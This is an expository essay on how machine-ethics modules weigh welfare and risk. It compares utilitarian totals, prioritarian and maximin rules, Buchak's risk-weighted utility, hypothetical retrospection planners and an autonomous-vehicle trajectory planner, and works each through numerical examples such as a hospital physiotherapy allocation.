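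The blog post discusses another objection, that the algorithm rewards people for being fragile. Suppose the passenger's chance of surviving a crash into the wall is 0.06 with a seat belt and 0.04 without one. The car swerves into the wall if the passenger is wearing the belt, but slows down if not, which raises the passenger's chance of survival to 0.99. The reply is that such dilemmas are rare and seat belts are useful in every other crash, which seems correct.

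Ties need more care. If two actions have the same lowest probability, the algorithm "masks" that value and compares the next lowest. If no difference ever appears, it chooses at random. Leben added both steps to Rawls's rule. Suppose a car can brake or steer, with these chances of survival:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Steer | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

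Steering is better for person 2 and worse for nobody. If masking removes every 0.05, the lowest remaining values are 0.90 for braking and 0.50 for steering, so the car brakes. If masking removes only one 0.05 from each action, the lowest remaining values are 0.05 for braking and 0.50 for steering, so the car steers. The blog post's description allows either reading. A programmer should use the version that removes one value at a time, which economists call leximin.

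### A planner that mixes principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) covers everyday driving as well as dilemmas. Its planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments, calculates the risk each path poses to every road user, and takes the path that minimizes a cost function.

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on the masses and speeds involved, the angle of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It excludes age and sex by design. The planner uses a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if it has no better option. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making*, a 2023 follow-up, found in 2,000 simulated scenarios that lowering this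 limit can reduce risks.

The planner then adds up several costs, each with its own weight:

- the average risk, which the paper calls the Bayes principle and describes as utilitarian
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, for equality
- the greatest harm that any possible collision would do, raised to a power γ of at least 1, for maximin
- a discount on the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, which the planner subtracts.

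Comfort and travel time also count when an acceptable path is available.

The maximin cost ignores probability, so it depends on the worst outcome as well as the worst-off person. Suppose a car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist. If the car keeps course, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision that would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.9. If it swerves, there is a 1 in 20 chance of a crash that would cause the passenger a harm of 0.8. Swerving has more than 400 times the expected harm of keeping course. Each total in the table is the sum of the average, equality and maximin costs with equal weights, assuming that both paths are acceptable and equally fast and comfortable.

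| | Keep course | Swerve | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1 | 0.900 | 0.860 | Swerve |
| γ = 30 | 0.043 | 0.061 | Keep course |
| γ = 30, and 18 people nearby at no risk | 0.042 | 0.007 | Swerve |

Geisslinger and colleagues introduce γ because collision probabilities are usually low, and a large enough γ gives the sensible answer when only two people are present. But the answer changes back when 18 more people are standing safely on the pavement. They lower the average risk and the average difference in risk but leave the greatest harm unchanged. If the planner used only averages, these bystanders wouldn't affect its choice, since the same people are present whichever path it takes. They affect it here because the planner adds the averages to a cost that doesn't shrink as the crowd grows.

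The equality cost can lead to levelling down. Suppose two road users face risks of 0.04 and 0.01 on one path, and 0.04 each on another, with the same possible harms. With equal weights, the average and equality costs add up to 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055 on the first path and 0.04 + 0 = 0.04 on the second. The planner therefore chooses the second path, which quadruples one person's risk and benefits nobody. More generally, with n road users, raising the lowest risk by a small amount d raises the average by d/n and lowers the equality cost by 2d/n, so the equality weight must be less than half the weight on the average to prevent levelling down.

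The responsibility discount, as printed in the paper, has a more serious fault. The average divides each person's risk by the number of road users, but the discount doesn't. If there are four road users and the planner considers a cyclist half responsible, the cyclist's risk has a weight of 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 in the sum of these two costs, so endangering the cyclist lowers that sum. The paper says that giving both costs the same weight prevents this, but this example already does so. Dividing the discount by the number of road users as well would prevent it.

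Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others built to be dangerous. They weighted all the principles equally except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one that considers only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner's car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, while other road users faced much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm in the few simulated accidents mostly fits this pattern, though harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

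These results are good evidence that a car should count other people's risks, but they don't show that priority or equality adds anything, because none of the three planners minimised average risk alone. Testing a planner that does would take little effort. The public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, includes settings for the same three planners, and a full run takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. TUM (2023), the researchers' university in Munich, announced plans to test the software on a research vehicle called EDGAR.

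### Weights for groups and totals for events

The group weights in Berreby and colleagues' framework could look like a way to give priority to the worse off. In their examples, saving children may matter more than saving adults, and harming healthy people may matter more than harming declining patients.

Like Hibbard's fourfold weight on the victim, such weights violate equal counting, because swapping two people from different groups can change the score. They don't give priority to the worse off, because they depend on the group and not on how well off its members are. The second example gives more weight to people who are better off.

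Even a weight chosen to help the worse off behaves differently from a concave function. Suppose Cora belongs to a group with weight 2 and Dev to one with weight 1, and the machine can move welfare between them without loss. Cora starts at 1 and Dev at 100. Each unit moved from Dev to Cora adds 2 to the weighted total and subtracts 1, so the machine continues until Cora has 101 and Dev has 0. A prioritarian would stop at 50.5 each, since neither would then be worse off. In their medical case, Berreby and colleagues set every group weight to 1, so the problem doesn't affect their results.

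Their "principle of least bad consequence" resembles maximin. It forbids any action whose worst consequence is worse than another action's worst consequence. But a consequence in this framework is an event whose score is a total across everyone it affects. In the medical case, the worst events are 20 deaths under Alpha, 25 under Beta and 30 under Gamma, so the principle permits only Alpha. Under maximin over persons, the three treatments would tie, since the worst-off person dies under each.

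The difference matters more when the harms are unequal. Suppose one policy gives 30 people a headache, scored at −1 each, and another kills one person, scored at −20. If the modeller enters the headaches as a single event, its score is −30, and the principle permits only the killing. If the modeller enters them as 30 separate events, the principle forbids the killing. Maximin over persons forbids the killing either way, because nobody fares worse than −1 under the headache policy. Berreby and colleagues present the principle as a rule for uncertainty, which assumes that each action will have its worst possible result. But in their medical case the deaths and the cures all happen, so the rule ignores the cures.

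### Other welfare functions in learning systems

Machine learning researchers now treat adding up welfare as one option among several. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists utilitarian welfare, a version with an adjustable weight on equity, Nash welfare, and the welfare of the worst-off person. It calls the last of these extremist and notes that some variants relax it.

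*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) covers most of this range with a single formula, the generalised p-mean:

M(p) = ((w₁ᵖ + … + wₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the formula gives the average. At p = 0, it has to be defined separately, as the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest value. For a fixed group, p = 0.5 ranks options exactly as the sum of square roots does. All the values must be above zero, so the designer still has to choose what level counts as zero.

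The right setting of p isn't obvious, and its effect depends on the case. Cora and Dev's program switches from plan A to plan B once p falls below about 0.91, which is close to the plain average. Leben's car switches from swerving to slowing down only when p falls below about −0.82. A designer who wants to help Cora and doesn't want the car to run over four pedestrians can choose any p between those two values. The paper studies portfolios of policies for different values of p and leaves the choice to the people who have to justify it.

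With only one person, all these functions lead to the same choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives this as the reason single-agent reinforcement learning avoids the moral questions that dominate multi-agent work. Its prisoner's dilemma doesn't separate the functions either. Mutual cooperation has a total of 6 and mutual defection a total of 2, and with equal shares the worse-off player also does better under cooperation. An experiment on priority needs a case like Cora and Dev's, where helping the worse-off person lowers the total.

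Choosing total welfare as the goal doesn't guarantee that training will maximize it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how users' total welfare changes when training from human feedback gives slightly more weight to one source of data. These effects average to zero across the sources once training settles, but each effect would have to be zero if the weights were the best ones for total welfare. For example, if two equally weighted sources have effects of +3 and −3, the average is zero, yet moving weight from the second source to the first would still raise total welfare.

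Giving priority to the worse off also requires choosing the period over which to measure a person's welfare. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) applies the total, the minimum and the product to systems that allocate resources repeatedly, and argues for giving less weight to what people received long ago. With a discount of 0.9 a week, for example, a hardship from a year ago has less than half a percent of its original weight. Discounting suits a designer who wants to help whoever is badly off now. A prioritarian who cares about whole lives would object, because it treats a person with years of past hardship the same as someone who has always been comfortable.

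A person's welfare also depends on decisions that other systems make. *Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post about Rawlsian fairness in algorithms, argues that even if each model satisfies maximin, the models together may not. Suppose one program allocates care hours and another allocates transport, and each adds to Cora's and Dev's welfare.

| | Option 1 (Cora, Dev) | Option 2 (Cora, Dev) | Maximin chooses |
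| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care program | 4, 5 | 10, 3 | Option 1 |
| Transport program | 4, 5 | 3, 10 | Option 1 |
| Both together | 8, 10 | 13, 13 | Option 2 |

If each program applies maximin to its own numbers, Cora ends up with 8 and Dev with 10, although both could have had 13. Two programs that each maximised their own total would have chosen option 2, because maximising each part of a sum also maximises the whole. A prioritarian program doesn't have this advantage in general, because it can't work out how much a bus ride for Cora matters without information about how well the rest of her life is going.

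## Expected utility and other ways to weigh risk

The care program in Cora and Dev's case had exact information about how well off each plan would leave them. A real program would have only probabilities, so it would need a rule for combining possible outcomes as well as a rule for combining different people's well-being.

### Actual results and expected results

A module that chooses in advance must go by expected results, although some utilitarians think the right act is the one that actually turns out best. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson illustrated the difference with a case about a doctor and three drugs. Drug A would partly relieve a patient's skin complaint. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. If death counts as 0, partial relief as 80 and a cure as 100, A has an expected value of 80, and B and C have 50 each.

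The doctor should clearly prescribe A, although A is certain not to be the best drug. Picking the act most likely to be best would wrongly reject A, because A has no chance of being best and B has a 50% chance. Actual results are still useful for checking whether the module's forecasts were accurate. But one bad outcome doesn't show that the module chose badly, just as a lucky cure wouldn't justify prescribing B.

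### The argument for averaging

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) compares an even chance of saving eight lives with a one-in-three chance of saving nine. The first saves four lives in expectation and the second saves three, so the first has the higher expected utility.

One argument for maximizing expected utility is that it works well in the long run. Over thousands of independent choices, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected one. The argument is much weaker for a choice that a machine makes only once.

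Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers single choices too, and its most disputed condition is independence. Suppose you will get a fixed prize if a coin lands heads, and your choice of K or L if it lands tails. If you prefer K to L, independence requires you to choose K before the toss, because your choice matters only if the coin lands tails.

The theorem allows some caution about risk, because its utilities need not equal welfare. For example, a module might have to choose between a sure total welfare of 40 and a gamble with an even chance of 100 or 0. A module that averages total welfare scores the gamble at 50 and chooses it. One that averages the square root of total welfare scores the gamble at 5 and the sure total at 6.3, so it chooses the sure total. Both modules meet the theorem's four conditions.

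The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that expected utility requires measuring all outcomes on one exact scale. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, explain this with his example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is obviously worth more than the apple, but nobody can say how much more.

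This hardly matters with a fair coin, because tossing is better as long as the holiday is worth more than two apples. But it matters a lot if the chance of winning is one in 2,000, because the gamble is worth a quarter of an apple if the holiday is worth 500 apples, and two and a half apples if it is worth 5,000. Hansson's objection is therefore most serious for remote chances of very good or very bad outcomes, which are common in safety decisions.

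A defender can build the scale by asking how likely the holiday must be before someone would give up the apple for a chance at it. But people may have no definite answer, and someone who thinks a holiday is better than any number of apples may give up the apple for any chance of the holiday, however small, which violates the continuity condition.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak, an American philosopher, keeps the exact scale but replaces the average. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains her risk-weighted utility as follows. List the possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The score is then:

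R = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r turns a probability into a weight. It satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

If r(p) = p², the even chance of 100 or 0 scores 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25. That is less than 40, so the module refuses the gamble even though its expected utility is higher. Because the probability is squared, the score equals what the module would get on average if it played the gamble twice and kept the worse result.

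Buchak gives the example of a person who has a dull job with a utility of 4 and could join a start-up instead. Joining has a 20% chance of leading to a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7.

| Benefit | Chance of getting it | Weight if r(p) = p² | Weight if r(p) = √p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 more | 80% | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2 more | 30% | 0.09 | 0.55 |
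| 1 more | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Score of the start-up | 4.01 (expected utility) | 3.10 | 4.88 |

An expected-utility maximiser would just about join, someone who squares the probabilities would stay, and someone who takes their square roots would join eagerly.

This kind of caution differs from averaging the square root of total welfare. Suppose 1,000 more units of welfare are safe whatever the machine does. The square-root module now chooses the gamble (32.4 against 32.2), because 100 is small compared with 1,000. The module with r(p) = p² still rejects it (1,025 against 1,040).

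Buchak argues that the value and probability of each outcome don't determine how to trade better outcomes against worse ones. As Easwaran (2026) summarises her reasoning in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better, but not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. Buchak allows a wide range of risk functions, though she thinks it unreasonable to give up most good things in life by never leaving home for fear of an accident. A designer therefore has to choose the risk function r, and the machine will refuse the gamble if r(0.5) is below 0.4.

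### Plans and repeated gambles

Risk weighting violates independence, so a module that uses it can make a plan and then abandon it. For example, suppose the module gets 100 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the module can either take 40 or toss again for 100 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Plan for tails | Score before the first toss | Score after tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss again | 0.75² × 100 = 56.25 | 25 |
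| Take 40 | 40 + 0.5² × 60 = 55 | 40 |

Before the first toss, the module plans to toss again, but once the coin lands tails, it takes the 40 instead. It would give up one unit of welfare beforehand to prevent this change of plan. An expected-utility module would choose to toss again at both points.

Buchak discusses this objection in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) and denies that such preferences are irrational. She argues that a person can foresee the problem and either stick to the plan or choose only among plans they will actually carry out. Sticking to a plan is easy for a machine, because a programmer can store the plan. But two machines with the same choice between 40 and a toss would then act differently just because one had made a plan earlier. That is hard to justify to the people affected, for whom the earlier toss no longer makes any difference.

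Another objection is that refusing each gamble can leave the module worse off over a long series. If it chooses between the toss and the sure 40 a hundred times and always takes the 40, it ends up with 4,000. Always tossing would have brought more with a probability of about 97%. The natural reply for Buchak is to score the whole series as one gamble. With r(p) = p², a hundred tosses score about 4,718, so the module accepts them. Even eight tosses are enough, since they score about 321 and eight sure payments total 320.

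With this reply, the theory avoids recommending a foolish policy, but it also differs much less from expected utility. A hospital robot that makes thousands of small, independent choices should then come close to maximising expected utility. The difference remains when the risks are linked. If a new drug will give either all of a hundred patients 100 or all of them 0, the series scores only 2,500, and the module chooses the sure 4,000.

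### Maximin over outcomes

Maximin over outcomes ranks actions by their worst possible outcome. An agent following it would refuse the even chance of 100 or 0, and would also refuse a 99.9% chance of 100, because the worst outcome is still 0. In Buchak's formula, maximin is the extreme case in which r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1.

The rule is attractive in practice because it needs no probabilities and only a ranking of outcomes, so Hansson's objection to exact scales doesn't apply. Easwaran finds it most natural for an agent with no idea how likely the outcomes are.

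A machine with even rough probabilities should use them, though. Maximin ranks a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 100 equally, since both can end in 0. Easwaran points out that this violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of utility and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Almost every route a car can take includes some chance of a fatal crash, so a maximin module that counted all of these outcomes would often rank all the routes equally.

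Easwaran's own version gives the worst outcome infinite weight, but when the worst outcomes are equal, it breaks the tie by comparing the other outcomes. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst outcome would still take precedence over any other benefit.

### From risks to people

Buchak's formula applies to people as well as to outcomes if shares of the population replace the probabilities. Her start-up example then becomes a policy that leaves 20% of people with a utility of 1, 50% with 4, 29% with 6 and 1% with 7.

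Her argument for using it this way starts behind the veil of ignorance. Like Harsanyi, she gives people there an equal chance of being anyone, but they choose by risk-weighted utility rather than Harsanyi's expected utility or Rawls's maximin.

That still leaves the choice of risk function. Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. You might risk heat on yourself, but if you don't know your acquaintance's attitude to risk, you should use ice. Buchak concludes that when we choose for strangers, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. Applied behind the veil, this gives more weight to people who are worse off than others, a view she calls relative prioritarianism.

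With r(p) = p², Cora and Dev's plan A (1 and 100) scores 25.75 and plan B (16 and 81) scores 32.25, so plan B wins. Plan B still wins if we add 200 to everyone's welfare, whereas that addition reversed the result with square roots. A designer who uses ranks therefore doesn't have to decide what a welfare of zero means.

The drawback of weighting people by rank is that people whom a decision doesn't affect can change the verdict. Suppose there are two people, Cora and Dev, and Cora is worse off. Her weight is 3 and his is 1, so a change that costs her 1 and gives him 2 makes things worse overall. If we add a third person who is better off than both, the weights become 5, 3 and 1. The same change is now an improvement, since Dev's gain counts as 2 × 3 = 6 and Cora's loss as 5. The third person makes no difference under an ordinary prioritarian sum, because the verdict depends on how well off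 Cora and Dev are in absolute terms.

Buchak cites an experiment in which people gave the worst off about five times as much weight as the best off, but weren't nearly as cautious about their own health. Her theory can explain the difference because it permits people to take more risks for themselves than we may impose on strangers. She treats the results only as suggestive.

*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that the argument from the veil breaks down once the distributions themselves are uncertain. It can then go against everybody's preferences, and even recommend an option that guarantees a worse distribution. Here is how that can happen with r(p) = p²:

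| | Heads | Tails | Score of one combined gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan C | Both people get 101 | Both get 40 | 55.25 |
| Plan D | Both people get 100 | One gets 100, the other 0 | 56.25 |

Buchak's rule for distributions ranks plan C above plan D whether the coin lands heads (101 against 100) or tails (40 against 25). But someone behind the veil who might be either person would treat each plan as a single gamble and choose plan D.

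Buchak's paper covers only distributions that are certain, so it doesn't commit her to plan D. A designer could score each final distribution by rank and then average the scores, which favours plan C by 70.5 to 62.5. But this weakens the argument from the veil of ignorance, because a person behind the veil would have chosen plan D.

### When priority meets a coin toss

Suppose the care program can either give Cora and Dev a welfare of 36 each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 100 and which gets 0. A prioritarian who takes square roots of welfare has to decide when to take them. Ex ante priority takes the square root of each person's expected welfare before the toss. Ex post priority takes the square root of each person's welfare in each possible outcome, adds these up, and then averages the totals across outcomes.

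| Rule | Toss the coin | 36 each | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total welfare | 100 | 72 | Toss |
| Ex ante priority | √50 + √50 = 14.1 | √36 + √36 = 12 | Toss |
| Ex post priority | √100 + √0 = 10 | √36 + √36 = 12 | 36 each |
| Maximin over outcomes, using the total | 100 | 72 | Toss |
| Maximin over persons, after the toss | 0 | 36 | 36 each |

The toss is risky for Cora and for Dev, but the total is 100 either way, so caution about the total, however strong, cannot make a module refuse it. The prioritarian verdicts differ whenever the sure amount is between 25 and 50 each.

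Ex ante priority has the advantage of matching the judgment of both people, who each expect 50 from the toss. It also explains why tossing a coin seems fairer than giving Dev the 100. It scores a fair toss at 14.1 and giving Dev the 100 at 10, whereas ex post priority scores both at 10.

But ex ante priority can send a program into a loop. Once the coin has landed in Dev's favour, his prospect is 100 and Cora's is 0, which scores 10. Another toss would score 14.1, so a program that recalculates after each toss will keep tossing and never hand anything over. The designer has to make the program record that both people have already had their chance.

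Ex post priority avoids the loop. But its willingness to overrule everyone concerned is especially strange when only one person is involved.

### One person with two possible futures

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, use one-person cases to object to prioritarianism. In Parfit's numerical version, Tom is equally likely to be at level 10 or level 80, and nobody can ask him what he wants. Treatment X would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, and treatment Y would raise him to 91 if he is at 80.

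| | If Tom is badly off | If Tom is well off | Expected welfare | Expected square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment X | 20 | 80 | 50 | 6.71 |
| Treatment Y | 10 | 91 | 50.5 | 6.35 |

Ex post priority chooses X, although Y is slightly better for Tom in expectation. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that this treats Tom's two possible futures as if they belonged to different people. A chance of a larger gain for Tom can compensate him for a loss, but a gain for Ted can't. They think it would be reasonable to maximise Tom's expected welfare, at least if we set aside how he compares with others.

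Parfit replies by adding Ted, who is well off if Tom is badly off and badly off if Tom is well off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that we should now help whoever is badly off. But Tom's prospects are the same as before. Parfit asks why, if Tom could complain about Y in the case with Ted, he couldn't make the same complaint when he is alone.

One possible answer is that somebody is certain to be badly off in the case with Ted, while in the case with only Tom, he may be fine. Parfit thinks this makes no difference, because if we ought to do something when its good effect is certain, we ought also to do it when that effect is likely. This is a good reply to an argument about complaints, but it is less convincing against the simpler thought that Tom might well choose Y if he cared only about his own welfare.

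Thomas Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) gives a narrower defence than Parfit's. Porter argues that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, the fact that different people have different lives to lead. Prioritarianism may disregard the unity of one person's life, but he doesn't think this straightforwardly counts against it as a view about distributive justice. His defence leaves open whether a care robot with one patient should use ex post priority at all.

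X also scores higher than Y under Buchak's rule for strangers, by 35 to 30.25 when r(p) = p². But if Tom can say that he would rather take the gamble, she thinks we should choose as he would, so her reason for choosing X no longer applies. A robot that can talk to its patient should therefore ask what the patient prefers before it acts on Buchak's rule. Under ex post priority, X is still the better choice even if Tom prefers the gamble.

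### Hypothetical retrospection

Builders of ethical machines have mostly avoided these questions. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) observe that most systems either assume that the results of actions are certain, as HERA does, or maximise expected utility. The Utilibot project, a 2005 design for household robots, maximised expected utility.

In their 2023 paper, Kolker and colleagues turned Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection into a program. Hansson recommends imagining each way a decision could turn out and asking whether you could still defend the decision afterward. The program's utilitarian version has four steps.

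1. List every action's possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, form the argument that it was acceptable to choose the action that led to it.
3. Compare each outcome with every outcome of the other actions. The better outcome attacks the worse one's argument, but the attack fails if the action behind the worse outcome had the higher expected utility.
4. For each action, add up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments no other outcome attacks. Choose the action with the highest sum.

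In the apple case, someone who tosses the coin and wins has nothing to regret. Someone who tosses and loses has less than an apple, but can defend the choice because the toss was the better bet. Someone who takes the apple can't defend the choice that way, because the toss offered a good chance of something much better. The toss therefore scores 1 and the apple 0. The toss also has higher expected utility if the holiday is worth more than two apples.

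This version always gives the highest score to the action with the highest expected utility, as long as all utilities are on one scale and only one action has that highest value. Every attack on that action fails, so it scores 1. Any other action has a lower expected utility, so at least one of its outcomes must be worse than one of the best action's outcomes. That outcome has no defence, so the action scores less than 1.

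The program's main test fits this result. A university library system can recommend a useful book to a student who has left revision to the last night, but only by using data about what other students borrowed. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but there is a 5% chance that the other students find out their data was used. Passing is worth 1.

| Value of the others finding out | Recommend | Don't recommend | Verdict of both methods |
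| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |

The program also accepts verbal estimates such as "probable", which it converts to 75%, plus or minus 12 percentage points. A range that wide could easily change the verdict in the last row.

Hypothetical retrospection does differ from expected utility when the designer sorts utilities into classes, so that anything in a higher class outweighs everything in a lower one. Kolker and colleagues use these classes to answer Hansson's objection. If a holiday is in a higher class than apples, the program gives up a lifetime's supply of apples for even a one-in-a-million chance of winning the holiday. Kolker and colleagues admit that so small a chance is a weak reason to give up the apples. Sorting utilities into classes removes the need for an exact exchange rate between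 apples and holidays, but it also discards the rough one that everybody has.

A designer who wants more caution could change step 3 to compare risk-weighted utilities. The program would then choose the sure 40 over the even chance of 100 or 0. The published utilitarian version explains its choice in a way people may find natural, but it treats risk the same way expected utility does.

### Planning with several moral theories

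The 2025 paper extends the method from single actions to whole policies. The planner first discards any policy if another is better on at least one consideration and at least as good on the rest. It then forms an argument for each possible history of each remaining policy, and the histories attack one another as before.

Attacks can come from several moral theories, and the designer can rank some theories above others. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability that it ends in a history under attack, added up over the theories. The planner picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

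The test case is an old puzzle about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait for a delivery or steal from his neighbour Carla, who may need her insulin herself. In a small version of the puzzle, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits, while stealing at once leads to 0.5 deaths on average between the two of them, so expected utility favours stealing.

Now suppose the planner gives equal rank to an absolute ban on stealing. A plan to steal immediately breaks the ban in every history, so its non-acceptability is 1. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, the chance that Hal dies when theft might have saved him, so the planner waits. Making each death count ten times as much wouldn't change this, because the planner adds up the probabilities of blame and ignores how bad the outcomes are.

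In the full experiment, Hal has to survive for 200 minutes, divided into ten-minute steps. Kolker and colleagues treated concern for Hal and concern for Carla as separate moral theories.

| Theories | Policy | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hal and Carla ranked equally | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Hal ranked first | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
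| Carla ranked first | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Both equal, with a ban on stealing | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |

If we add the two people's utilities, stealing has the higher total, −10.03 to −10.21, so equal ranking again gives the same verdict as expected total utility. The agreement isn't guaranteed here, because the planner never adds Hal's utility to Carla's.

The definitions in Kolker and colleagues' paper suggest that the value of 0.109 comes from histories in which Carla dies. They say it probably comes from histories in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but no policy offers Hal better prospects than stealing, so concern for him can't produce a successful attack on stealing. The value also matches the chance that Hal survives two steps without being caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128) and that Carla then dies within 18 steps.

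The same 0.128 explains why the ban raised non-acceptability only from 0.109 to 0.237, and why the planner still chose to steal. Hal usually dies or gets caught before he can take anything, so most histories of the stealing policy contain no theft. But a ban on theft in every case should not become easier to override just because the thief will probably fail.

The planner handled this problem, which has 286 combinations of situation and time, in less than a tenth of a second. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

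## One allocation decision under every variant

Kolker and colleagues' planner can weigh several moral theories at once, but most modules contain just one, and a designer has to pick it. To see how much the pick matters, take a hospital program that allocates one month of a physiotherapist's time among three patients. Ann is badly off, with a welfare of 4. Ben and Cal are doing fairly well, at 49 each. The program can leave the time unused or choose one of three options:

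- Option A is regular sessions for Ben and Cal, which would raise each of them to 64.
- Option B is regular sessions for Ann, which would raise her to 25.
- Option C is an intensive new course for Ben and Cal. It has an even chance of raising both to 100 and an even chance of injuring both, which would leave them at 36.

Welfare is pleasure minus pain, except in the row on preferences. If an option doesn't help someone, their welfare stays the same. The numbers are invented to make the variants disagree, so the case can't show how often they would disagree in a real hospital.

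| Rule | Do nothing | A | B | C | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected total | 102 | 132 | 123 | 140 | C |
| Risk-weighted total, r(p) = p² | 102 | 132 | 123 | 108 | A |
| Ex post priority, square roots | 16 | 18 | 19 | 18 | B |
| Ex ante priority, square roots | 16 | 18 | 19 | 18.5 | B |
| Maximin over persons | 4 | 4 | 25 | 4 | B |
| Satisfied preferences | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | A |
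| Best code, after loss of trust | 102 | 120 | 123 | 115 | B |
| Expected total of at least 120 | 102 | 132 | 123 | 140 | A, B and C permitted |

Option C's total is 204 if the course works and 76 if it fails, which averages 140. The risk-weighted total is 108, which is the full 76 plus the extra 128 multiplied by 0.5².

In the preference row, each patient rates the options from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Ann gives 1 to B and 0 to the others. Ben and Cal each give 1 to A, 0 to B and 0.3 to C, because they don't want to risk an injury. But C gives each of them an expected welfare of 68, compared with 64 under A. If they cared only about expected welfare, they would rate C at 1 and A at about 0.79, and C would win. So the preference module and the expected-total module choose different options because Ben and Cal are cautious, not because of a dispute about whether pleasure is what matters. The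 risk-weighted module also builds in caution, but it uses the designer's attitude to risk rather than the patients'.

The rule-utilitarian row compares three codes. In this case "highest expected total" leads to C, "highest certain total" to A, and "worst off first" to B. Suppose general adoption of these codes reduces the total per decision by 25, 12 and 0 respectively through lost trust, because people who expect a hospital to pass them over when they are badly off stop going there. That leaves 115, 120 and 123, so B's code wins. The result depends on the forecast of lost trust, since B's code wins only if its reduction is over 9 smaller than A's and over 17 smaller than C's.

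Four of the seven rules that pick a single option pick B, but that majority is not a reason to choose B, because three of the four are designed to favour the worse off and adding another prioritarian function would add another row for B. Only the plain expected total picks the option that might injure two patients and does nothing for the one who is worst off.

### How firm the verdicts are

The square root is only one possible setting. If the module raises each welfare level to a power k before adding them up, k = 0.5 gives the square roots in the table and k = 1 gives the plain total.

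Under ex post priority, B wins up to about k = 0.70 and C wins above that. At 0.7, C scores 40.04 and B scores 40.01. These scores rest on very rough estimates, so a designer who chooses 0.7 as a sensible compromise is letting an unreliable difference of 0.03 decide between B and C.

If somebody removes C from the list because it is too dangerous, the choice switches from B to A at a k of about 0.76. A module with k = 0.73 will therefore choose the gamble for Ben and Cal (C) when it is available, and Ann's sessions (B) when it isn't. Regular sessions for Ben and Cal (A) never come first under ex post priority while C is available, because B beats both A and C when k is below 0.70, and C beats A whenever k is above 0.5.

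Ex ante priority switches from B to C sooner, at k of about 0.62, because it applies the exponent to Ben's expected welfare of 68. For any k between 0.62 and 0.70, two prioritarians with the same exponent will choose different options only because one applies it before averaging over outcomes and the other applies it after.

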